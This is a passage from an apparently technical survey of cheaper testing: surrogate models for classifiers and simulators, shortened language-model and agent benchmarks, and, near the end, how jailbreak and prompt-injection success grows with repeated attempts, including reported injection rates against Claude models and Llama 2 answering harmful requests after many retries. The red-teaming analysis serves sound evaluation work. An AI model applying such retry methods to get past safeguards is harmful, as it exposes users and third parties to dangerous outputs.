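Rahman and Eisty set δ and both error rates to 5%. With those settings, the tester selects the picture if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and drops it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

If *h* is 10%, for example, each changed answer triples the ratio, and each unchanged answer multiplies it by 0.89. Three changed answers in a row select a picture, and 27 unchanged answers in a row drop it. A picture whose rate is close to 10% can take dozens of mutants, because the ratio drifts up and down without reaching either limit. Rahman and Eisty therefore capped the number of mutants. They started the cap at 100 and raised it until the test decided 90% of a small trial batch. They dropped any picture still undecided at the cap, and ranked the selected ones by how soon the test selected them.

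### What the detection rates imply

For the adversarial pictures, they used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the pixels that affect the output most. With two networks, two datasets, two attacks and three kinds of mutant, there were 24 comparisons. Their main measure was

detection rate = failures in the subset / the smaller of (size of the subset, failures in the whole set)

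Averaged over the 24 comparisons, Rahman and Eisty's surrogate method scored 0.911 and random choice scored 0.890. DeepGini scored 0.912, and ranking pictures by the target's highest class probability scored 0.924. The surrogate method beat random choice in 11 of the 12 comparisons with FGSM but in only five of the 12 with JSMA. Rahman and Eisty conclude that their method detects significantly more faults than the others, but the averages don't support this.

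The score for random choice is suspiciously high. If a random subset has fewer pictures than the whole set has failures, its expected detection rate is the share of pictures that fail. That share was between 25% and 42%, because the targets still classified 58% to 75% of the attacked pictures correctly. If the subset is larger than the number of failures, its expected rate is the share of the set that it contains. A random subset that scores 0.87, as in the first comparison, must therefore contain about 87% of the pictures, so using it would avoid only about 13% of the runs.

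Even this doesn't fit the other numbers. If the subset leaves out 13% of the pictures, and 42% of all pictures fail, the omitted pictures include at most 31% of the failures, so the worst possible selection would score 0.69. But in the same comparison, DSA scored 0.39, and another method that looks for unusual activations scored 0.18. The results can't all come from equally large subsets of the sets that Rahman and Eisty describe.

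The subsets may have come from a pool in which the target already got almost nine in ten pictures wrong. A small random subset would then score about 0.89 too. Under either explanation, a perfect method could beat random choice by only about 12%, so the conclusion changes little. The paper doesn't give the subset sizes or any running times, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right. It also reports detection rates of 1.06 for random choice and 1.003 for another baseline, which are impossible because a subset can't contain more failures than its own size or the total number of failures.

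Rahman and Eisty's method ordered the selected pictures no better than chance. Their score for the ordering depends on the average position of the failures in the list. In a random order, that average is the middle of the list, which gives a score of 0.5. The method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 comparisons. A tester who ran only the first tenth of the list would have found about a tenth of the list's failures.

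They also retrained the targets on the selected pictures. Accuracy on held-out adversarial pictures rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points when their method selected the training pictures and 11.7 points when the pictures were selected at random.

### Whether it saved any computing

FGSM and JSMA both use the target's gradients, so the target had already run on every picture before the selection began. For FGSM, this takes a forward and a backward pass, which together need about as much computation as three forward passes. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass, so skipping that check for 11% of the pictures saves less than 3% of the total computation. Rahman and Eisty also tuned the attacks by hand over several rounds, measuring the target's accuracy as they went, which took more runs.

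The mutants aren't free either. Multiplying out the layers of the standard designs for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels gives the following counts:

| Network | Multiplications per picture | Compared with 100 LeNet-5 mutants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.42 million | 1/100 |
| ResNet-20 | 41 million | about the same |
| VGG-16 | 313 million | 7.5 times as many |

A hundred mutants therefore need as much computation as one pass through ResNet-20. If the selection avoids 11% of the passes, it saves computation only when the sequential test decides after fewer than about 11 mutants on average for ResNet-20, or about 80 for VGG-16. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the surrogate.

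Avoiding full network runs could save very little compute in absolute terms. Running 10,000 images through VGG-16 takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, which a modern GPU can finish in a fraction of a second. Training LeNet-5 repeatedly almost certainly takes longer.

The method would make more sense for a much larger target that the tester can reach only through a vendor's interface. If the vendor returns only the final class, the tester can't use DeepGini, which needs probabilities. The tester would also need another way to make the adversarial pictures, for instance by attacking the surrogate, since such attacks often work on other networks too. Rahman and Eisty did not test that case.

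### Replacing part of a simulated system

A surrogate can save far more time when each run is a long simulation. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) describes an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. Five hundred such runs would take about a month, so a surrogate that avoids half of them would save time overall if it took less than about two weeks to build.

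A surrogate can replace just part of a system. In a driving simulator, much of the computation can go into producing realistic sensor readings and running the network that detects objects in them. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues replaced both steps with a small network in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021). The small network receives facts that the simulator already has, such as the position, speed and size of each nearby vehicle, plus an estimate of how much of the vehicle is hidden. It uses these to predict whether the real detector would detect the vehicle and where the detector would place it. The rest of the driving software then runs as usual.

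On a laptop processor, the detector took 1.51 seconds per frame and the surrogate 0.017, so the surrogate was about 90 times faster. The whole simulation became only about 19 times faster, because the simulator still had to update the scene and work out which vehicles were hidden. A graphics chip would have sped up the original detector and narrowed the gap.

The surrogate reproduced one dangerous mistake well. In a test where the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked car, the test car braked fully 13.5 seconds into the run with both the real detector and the surrogate. When the software received the true positions of all vehicles instead, the car needed less than a tenth of its braking power, so testing only with true positions would have missed the late braking.

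In a larger set of drives with a different detector, the cars hit other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with the true positions. But the surrogate can only miss or misplace existing vehicles, not report ones that aren't there. The real detector sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the route planner. The cars completed 82% of their routes on average with the real detector, compared with 94% with the surrogate. This surrogate is therefore suitable for studying missed vehicles but not unnecessary stops.

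### Imagining a run before paying for it

Training an agent by trial and error produces data that can be used to train a surrogate. Training involves thousands of episodes, and the log records each episode's starting conditions and whether the agent failed. An earlier tool, INDAGO, used these records to train a small network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions alone, then searched for conditions with a high predicted chance.

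Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, noted that such a search can keep returning variations of one failure. They changed it to also favour conditions unlike those already chosen. They found up to 83% more distinct failures than INDAGO for a simulated car and up to 40% more for a parking agent, counting each cluster of similar failures as one.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, used the part of the log that these tools ignore, which is what happened at every step of each episode. Their surrogate is a *world model*, a network that learns how the agent and its surroundings change from one step to the next. Given the layout of a new road, it predicts the agent's first steering command, then the situation that follows, then the next command, and so on until the imagined episode ends. At each step it also predicts the chance that the episode ends there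 and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

score = sum over all steps of (chance of ending at this step × chance that this ending is a failure)

Suppose an imagined episode has a 60% chance of ending at step 10, with a 90% chance of failure there, and a 40% chance of ending at step 20, with a 10% chance of failure there. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes for the same road.

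Step-by-step prediction made the biggest difference for DonkeyCar, a car that steers by camera. Xu and colleagues measured how well each version ranked failing roads above safe ones, on a scale where random order scores 0.115 and a perfect ranking scores 1. DreamTest scored 0.39, and a version that rated the road without predicting the drive scored 0.18. For a humanoid robot that has to stay upright, the two versions did about equally well, presumably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall.

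They then gave each method 50 runs in the real simulator and counted the failures not already in the training log. The table shows averages over ten repetitions with each method's best search procedure. DreamTest's score here is averaged over ten separately trained models.

| Agent | Log episodes that fail when re-run | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Best method without a surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
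| Parking | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The lead over the best other surrogate was statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues could run the tool by Bartlett and colleagues only on the parking agent, where it found 5.7 failures.

Every selected test was run in the simulator, so a wrong prediction wasted one run but did not add a false failure to the results. Repeats of known failures were a bigger waste. When a genetic search started from recorded DonkeyCar failures, 33 of the roughly 37 failures it found were exact copies of old ones. Ranking 3,000 new roads avoided this problem, and scoring them took about 30 seconds.

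### What DreamTest costs in time

The table counts failures per run, so it leaves out training time. For DonkeyCar, one model took about an hour to train, so ten would take about ten hours if trained one after another. Ranking the roads and running the best 50 took less than half an hour. A tester without a surrogate finds 0.7 failures per 50 runs, and would need about eight hours to find the 12.2 failures that DreamTest found. Training the ten models therefore takes longer than the time it saves in the first 50 runs. The tester can reuse the models for the next 50, and by the end of those runs they have saved time overall.

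A single surrogate model is more efficient at first. It found 7.7 failures after an hour of training and half an hour of testing. Finding that many without a surrogate would take about five hours.

This calculation depends heavily on the 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with another result. When Xu and colleagues re-ran roads from the DonkeyCar training log, 12.8% of them failed, so 50 similar roads should produce about six failures. For the other two agents, the log and the runs without a surrogate agree fairly well. Perhaps the logged roads were harder than those that the testing methods generated. If random roads really do fail 12.8% of the time, the ten models save only about 25 minutes per 50 runs and need about 24 such rounds to make up for the time spent training them. A tester can estimate the failure rate by running 50 random roads first, which takes half an hour.

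With a fast simulator, using the surrogate may never save time. In the quickest of the three environments, selecting and running 50 tests took about two minutes, while training ten models took more than three hours. The simulator could run well over 4,000 random tests in three hours, which would find more than 40 failures even at the parking agent's rate of about one per 100 random runs. Xu and colleagues intend the surrogate for slower systems, such as detailed simulators and physical robots, where a failed run can also cause damage.

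### Choosing between two simulators

A tester can run the system in a simpler simulator instead of building a model that imitates it. Sorokin and colleagues paired each of their realistic driving simulators with a simple one that skips the sensors and uses basic physics. The simple simulators were between 1.8 and 4 times faster. Their results often matched those of the realistic ones in safe scenarios, but they reproduced only 11% of the failures found in the realistic simulator for one driving system and 25% for the other.

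SimFusion, a method by Sorokin and colleagues, predicts only whether a simple simulator and a realistic one will agree on a scenario. To train the predictor, they ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. During testing, a search procedure proposes new scenarios, and SimFusion runs each one in the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80% and in the realistic one otherwise. The table shows how many failures the realistic simulator confirmed per search, on average, when every method had the same search time.

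| Scenario | Search time | Realistic simulator only | Surrogate that predicts the outcome | SimFusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking for a pedestrian | 3 hours | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 hours | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion used 31% fewer runs of the realistic simulator overall, but that can't fully explain its lead. In the cut-in scenario, it found 38% more failures than the realistic simulator alone, despite running slightly fewer tests in total (305 compared with 320). Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator directs the search towards different scenarios.

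Sorokin and colleagues also tried sending scenarios to one of the two simulators at random. SimFusion found 22% more failures than this random mix in the lane-change scenario, which implies the mix found about 36. Since the realistic simulator alone found 16 and SimFusion found 44, roughly 70% of the improvement came from mixing the simulators and the rest from predicting when they would agree. They credit the predictor with the gains, but a tester who doesn't have the compute to train one could get most of the benefit by mixing at random.

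Collecting the training data for the braking scenario took 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues spread that time over six searches, which raised the average time per failure from 44 seconds to 62. With only one search, the average would be about 150 seconds, compared with 142 seconds using the realistic simulator alone. SimFusion therefore starts to save time with the second search, when the average drops to 98 seconds. These times leave out the extra runs needed to confirm failures that first appeared in the simple simulator.

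### Finding the failures a surrogate misses

Confirming every reported failure on the full system removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch failing inputs that the surrogate wrongly passed. Sorokin and colleagues sampled tests that had passed in the simple simulator and had never been run in the realistic one. When they ran these in the realistic simulator, 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed. SimFusion found more failures than the other methods, but a pass in the simple simulator was weak evidence that a test was safe to skip.

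Nejati and colleagues describe three ways in which testers combine a surrogate with the real system, and they leave different gaps:

- The surrogate guides the whole search, and the tester runs only the final candidates on the real system. This needs the fewest full runs, but an error in the surrogate can send the entire search in the wrong direction.
- The surrogate discards only hopeless candidates, and the real system judges the rest. This avoids fewer runs but gives the surrogate less chance to discard a real failure.
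- Several surrogates judge each candidate, and the tester runs the real system when they disagree. A failure slips through only if they all make the same mistake, which can easily happen if they learned from the same data.

The tester cannot learn from any of these arrangements how many failures remain among the discarded inputs. As with the pictures that Hyundai could leave unlabelled, the tester has to check a random sample, here by running it on the full system. At a minute per run, a sample of 300 takes five hours, which the tester should add to the time spent on the surrogate when working out whether the surrogate saves time overall.

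Repeating the check during a search is useful because the search moves towards scenarios unlike those in the training data. When Sorokin and colleagues first evaluated SimFusion's predictor in the braking scenario, it recognised 97% of the cases where the simulators agreed, but only 72% of those in a small sample taken from the searches. Nejati and colleagues reviewed 14 surrogate methods, 12 of which keep updating the surrogate with new results during testing. SimFusion and DreamTest train theirs once, before testing starts. The random discards are especially useful for retraining because they include failures that the surrogate got wrong and that a tester who ran only the selected inputs would never see.

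## Shortening benchmarks for language models and agents

To save compute when testing a large language model, a tester has to decide which questions to skip before running any of them. Earlier models' results can help with this decision. Public leaderboards often record how hundreds of models did on every question of a *benchmark* (a test suite with a fixed scoring method), and these records show that many questions are redundant.

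A question doesn't help compare models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Two questions overlap if models that do well on one also do well on the other. Suppose four models answer one question correctly with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%, and another with probabilities of 95%, 75%, 50% and 20%. A fifth model's result on the first question is a good guide to its result on the second, so running both adds little information.

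### Anchor points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, found many such pairs in six standard collections of short language tasks, using 87 combinations of models and prompts. Their method computes the correlation between every two questions across at least ten earlier models, puts questions that go together into groups, and picks the most central question of each group as its *anchor point*. A new model answers only the anchor points, and its score is

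score = sum over groups of (group's share of the benchmark × probability of the correct answer on its anchor point)

If three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions, and the model gives the correct answers to their anchor points with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its score is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71.

Sets of 1 to 30 anchor points ranked models more accurately than random samples of the same size. In one example, a model's answers to 30 anchor points predicted its answers to the other 842 questions with 92% accuracy. But this works only if the new model tends to get the same groups of questions right or wrong together as the earlier models did. Vivek and colleagues found that patterns from BERT, an older family of language models, carried over poorly to other families. They recommend anchor points for quick checks during development, not as a replacement for large benchmarks.

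### Coarse-to-fine testing

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied how to shorten HELM, which then had about 65,000 questions in 16 groups called scenarios. Using a tenth of the questions in each scenario left the ranking of 37 models nearly unchanged, and using one in 400 still sorted the models into the right small clusters. Leaving out whole scenarios was much riskier, because the ranking depended heavily on which scenarios HELM included. It is therefore safer to shorten a benchmark by taking fewer questions from every part than by dropping parts.

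The Flash-HELM procedure starts with a small sample and enlarges it only if the model ranks high enough for its exact place to matter. The sample grows from 20 questions to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them. Suppose a rank based on 20 questions can be off by six places. A model that comes 30th is then 24th at best, so testing stops, because the procedure treats all places from 20th down as one group. A model that comes 22nd might really be 16th, so it goes on to 50 questions.

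Flash-HELM gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less compute, on seven models that Perlitz and colleagues had not used to design it. Twenty questions from each of 16 scenarios make 320, about a 200th of the full 65,000, so the largest saving presumably applies to the weakest models. Models that might rank first must still be run on the whole benchmark, and even the full HELM often could not separate models with neighbouring ranks.

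### Item response theory

School exams face a similar problem, and the statistics behind many of them, *item response theory*, also work for language models. The version that Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues used in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) gives the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software estimates all three from the earlier models' recorded answers. (Maia Polo and colleagues allow for several abilities, so α and θ are lists of numbers in their version.)

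Take two questions with α = 1, an easy one with β = −2 and a hard one with β = 2:

| Model | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (θ = −2) | 50% | 2% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | 98% | 50% |

A question is most useful when the tester can't guess the result. Its information about a model's ability is α² × *p* × (1 − *p*), which for the strong model is 0.25 for the hard question and 0.018 for the easy one. One hard question is therefore worth about 14 easy ones for the strong model, and the reverse is true for the weak model. *Adaptive testing* therefore re-estimates the model's ability after every answer and then asks the question with the most information at that ability.

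The tester can also use the estimated ability to predict how the model would do on questions it wasn't given. Suppose a benchmark has 60 copies of the easy question and 40 of the hard one. A new model answers ten hard questions and gets five right, which puts its ability at 2. Its predicted score is 79 out of 100, made up of the 5 correct answers observed, 15 from the other 30 hard questions and 59 from the easy ones. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 68 to 88. The prediction also assumes that a model able to answer hard questions can answer easy ones. If this model gets only 70% of the easy ones right, its true score is around 62, and testing it on more hard questions would not reveal the error.

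Maia Polo and colleagues group questions with similar values of α and β and pick one from each group, rather than simply taking the most informative questions. They then combine the model's answers to the chosen questions with predictions for the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 100 of about 14,000 questions were enough to estimate accuracy to within about 2 percentage points on average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 180 questions could replace 29,000.

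A random sample of about 400 questions would also have an average error of 2 points for a model with accuracy near 60%. So most of the 140-fold reduction on MMLU came from accepting an error of that size, and choosing the questions carefully contributed only a factor of about four.

### Whether the subsets hold for newer models

Maia Polo and colleagues also tested their subsets on the newest quarter of the models they had, and the errors stayed small. Those models were at most slightly more capable than the ones used to choose the questions, and the researchers warn that a rapid increase in ability could cause larger errors.

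*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* made the gap larger on purpose.

This 2026 paper chose questions using only the weaker half, or the weaker 70%, of a collection of models, and then tested those questions on the strongest 30%. Random sampling did better than every other method, including anchor points and the *tinyBenchmarks* estimate, except AIPW. AIPW corrects its predictions using errors on randomly drawn questions, and its lead over random sampling was within the margin of error. The same situation arises when someone tests a new model that is stronger than all earlier ones.

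Even without such a gap, very short benchmarks can rank only models that are far apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method could do this for models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions or more, random sampling was about as good as the other methods.

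Earlier studies had reported better results partly because their collections mixed strong and weak models, which made most pairs easy to rank. Yauney and colleagues also compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each. About half of the pairs (51%) differed by 5 points or less, too little for any method to rank them reliably with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points of each other.

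*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) chose questions by how much information each provides and found no reliable advantage over random choice at any subset size it tried.

Selection helps more when the new system closely resembles the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers test it repeatedly on 519 questions. Each run takes about three hours. The study used 287 runs from the first 28 days to choose questions and 287 runs from the next 24 days to check the results. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

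| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive testing, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Meta's team chose the fixed subset because it is simpler to operate. A random subset would need roughly 260 questions to match the error of the fixed subset with 200, so using the fixed subset saves about 60 questions per run.

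She and Lin also tried skipping questions whose results had been stable for a week and reusing the old results. This did worse than random sampling. With 69% of the questions run, the average error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%. Reusing an old result hides any change on that question, and the developers run the test to find such changes.

### Why agents save less

According to Hugging Face, shortening question-and-answer benchmarks yields 100- to 200-fold savings, compared with 2- to 3.5-fold for agent benchmarks. Agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions gives a margin of error of about ±10 points, which is precise enough for a rough ranking. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so its margin is already about ±14 points, and cutting it to 21 tasks would widen that to ±21.

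The tasks also overlap less. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga computed the correlation between agents' results on each pair of tasks in a benchmark. The average ranged from 0.03 for Online Mind2Web to 0.30 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. An agent's result on one task is therefore a weak predictor of its result on another. Noise between attempts probably explains part of the low correlation, since most of the benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task. Repeating the attempts would reduce the noise but use up the savings from running fewer tasks.

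Even in a shortened benchmark, each task requires a long rollout, and its result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of the model's contribution and the scaffold's. If the model and scaffold have each been tested in other combinations, the tester can estimate the new agent's ability without running it, about as accurately as by running it on ten random tasks. This doesn't work for an entirely new model, which has no earlier results to draw on.

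*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing agent tasks only by how informative they are tends to pick very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes the estimated score less accurate. The paper instead groups tasks by how often earlier agents passed them and takes the most informative ones from every group.

### The mid-difficulty filter

Ndzomga's own method is simpler. The tester keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, and runs new agents on those. With α = 1, a task's information is highest at a pass rate of 50% and is still 84% of that maximum at 30% or 70%.

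The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, a reduction of about 1.8 to 3.3 times. Hugging Face gives a slightly higher range of 2 to 3.5. The table shows the six benchmarks with cost data. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the full benchmark's, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Median saving per agent | Rank correlation, filter | Rank correlation, unluckiest random subset |
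| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | $189 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | $95 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | $70 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | $44 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | $39 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | $10 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

On average, random subsets did nearly as well as the filter on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified Mini, but clearly worse on CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web. The filter's main advantage is that it avoids the random subsets that happen to do badly.

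The filter first needs results from some full runs. Ndzomga suggests five to ten agents for a usable start and about fifteen for stable results. Running ten agents on all six benchmarks costs about $7,200 at median prices. The filter then saves about $450 per agent, so a tester who had to pay for those first runs would break even after about 16 more agents. Testers can avoid this cost if results for every task are already published, but many benchmarks publish only total scores. The filter also fails if too few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had four such tasks out of 65.

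Subsets predict agents' rankings much better than their absolute scores. When Ndzomga predicted full-benchmark scores from subsets, the best method for each benchmark explained 90% of the variation between agents if only one agent was new. This fell to 65% for agents with a new scaffold, and to 54% when a random fifth of the agents were new. The rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above in all three cases. A company can therefore use the filter to choose between two agents, but not to check whether an agent completes 95% of its tasks.

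A large jump in ability can also make the selected tasks useless. If an agent passes nearly all of them, they can't show how much it improved, because the filter removed the hard tasks that would show this. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark when this happens.

### What a shortened safety test can miss

Researchers have also reported large savings on safety benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used adaptive testing on six such benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts per model reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.91. But random choice did equally well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random choice did better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive testing had not reached that with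 3,000.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive and random selection of prompts on eight benchmarks and 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, score estimates from about ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

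These results are about ranking models and estimating average scores, but a safety tester usually needs to find the requests that make a particular model do something harmful. Both studies discarded prompts on which all the models behaved alike, because these don't help rank models, but a new model may obey a prompt that every earlier model refused.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and a new model gives a dangerous answer to three of them, all of which earlier models handled safely. A random subset of 100 prompts has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. A subset chosen for its information about the earlier models would include none of them, so rerunning it wouldn't reveal the failures. Likewise, in tests of dangerous abilities, the mid-difficulty filter drops any task that no earlier model could complete, so the tester won't notice the first model that can complete it.

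Small errors in an average also matter more when failures are rare. A 25-prompt test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which measures how strictly models refuse harmful requests, had a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost as large as the 5% failure rate of a model that responds safely 95% of the time. On one 1,000-prompt benchmark in Spagliardi and colleagues' study, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. A model that scores 0.957 gives 43 unsafe responses and a model that scores 0.999 gives one, but on a random subset of 50 prompts, their expected numbers of unsafe responses are about two and zero.

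An average score is less useful in adversarial testing, because an attacker looks for the prompts that work and ignores the rest. A good average therefore gives little protection. New attacks may also succeed on prompts that older attacks never broke, which would make the old results a poor guide to which prompts matter. Both studies used single prompts and responses, so they don't show whether the savings would hold for long conversations or agents. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that new benchmarks may lack the earlier results these methods need, and that some safety-critical tasks require full coverage.

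When a benchmark consists of single prompts, running all of it is often affordable. At the API prices in the earlier example, all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts would cost about $34 to run, or $320 with long reasoning, plus the cost of judging the responses. That is a small expense when deciding whether to release a model, so shortened versions make more sense for the many tests run during development.

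Even there, adding random prompts gives a developer some chance of catching unexpected failures. With a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, a nightly test could use 100 selected prompts and a fresh random 100 from the other 900. Over 30 nights, each of those 900 prompts would have a 97% chance of being used at least once, and the tests would take a fifth of the compute needed to run the full benchmark every night.

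## Testing language models adversarially with a limited number of attempts

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it can refuse a harmful request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. A tester must therefore decide which requests to include and how many attempts to make at each. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack produces the targeted behaviour within a stated number of attempts. ASR@1 is the rate for one attempt per request, and ASR@100 is the rate for up to 100.

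### How the success rate grows with attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

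Suppose a test has only two requests. Model A gives a harmful answer to the first on 1% of attempts and to the second on 5%. Model B always refuses the first and gives a harmful answer to the second on 6% of attempts. The table shows the expected success rates.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 23% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

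With one attempt, both models look fairly safe and equally so, but with 100, both look unsafe and A is clearly worse. A tester can't calculate the later rows from the first one, because the later rows depend on how the 3% is spread over the requests.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the rate at 100 attempts would be over 99%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

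The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original wording. With one attempt per request, their judge model found no harmful answers. With 100 attempts per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

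### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests takes 159,000 calls. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the result from 100 attempts per request, which takes a tenth of the calls.

They let each request have its own success chance θ and assume that these chances follow a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at θ is proportional to

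θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

and the average chance is α / (α + β). When α is well below 1, many requests have a chance close to zero.

A request survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive, which for large *N* is approximately

1 − ASR@*N* ≈ *c* × *N*^(−α)

Here *c* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the extension of the factorial to fractions. The power law arises because the requests still unbroken after *N* attempts are mostly those with a chance below about 1/*N*. Under a beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance that low shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α).

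With a larger α, the success rate therefore approaches 100% faster. (A remark in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formula is clear.) Making ten times as many attempts cuts the surviving share to 40% of its previous value when α = 0.4, but only to 63% when α = 0.2.

To estimate α and β, the tester makes *n* attempts at every request, continuing after the first success, and counts the successes. A computer then finds the parameters that make those counts most probable. Feng and colleagues got their best predictions by starting from the measured ASR@*n* and using only α from the fit:

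ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* / *N*)^α

Turning the formula round gives *Budget@τ*, the number of attempts per request at which the success rate reaches τ:

Budget@τ ≈ *n* × ((1 − ASR@*n*) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

Suppose 100 attempts per request break 60% of the requests, and the fit gives α = 0.4. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Budget@90% is 100 × 4^2.5, or 3,200 attempts. A single attempt would succeed less than 4% of the time.

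The two predictions aren't equally reliable. The table shows what happens if the estimate of α is slightly off.

| α | ASR@1000 | Budget@90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | 10,200 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1,600 |

An error of 0.1 in α changes the predicted success rate by only three or four percentage points, but it can halve or triple the predicted budget. A tester who uses Budget@τ should therefore report the budget as a range, which Feng and colleagues' method can compute from the uncertainty in α.

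### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to find the true rates. They then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 of those attempts per request.

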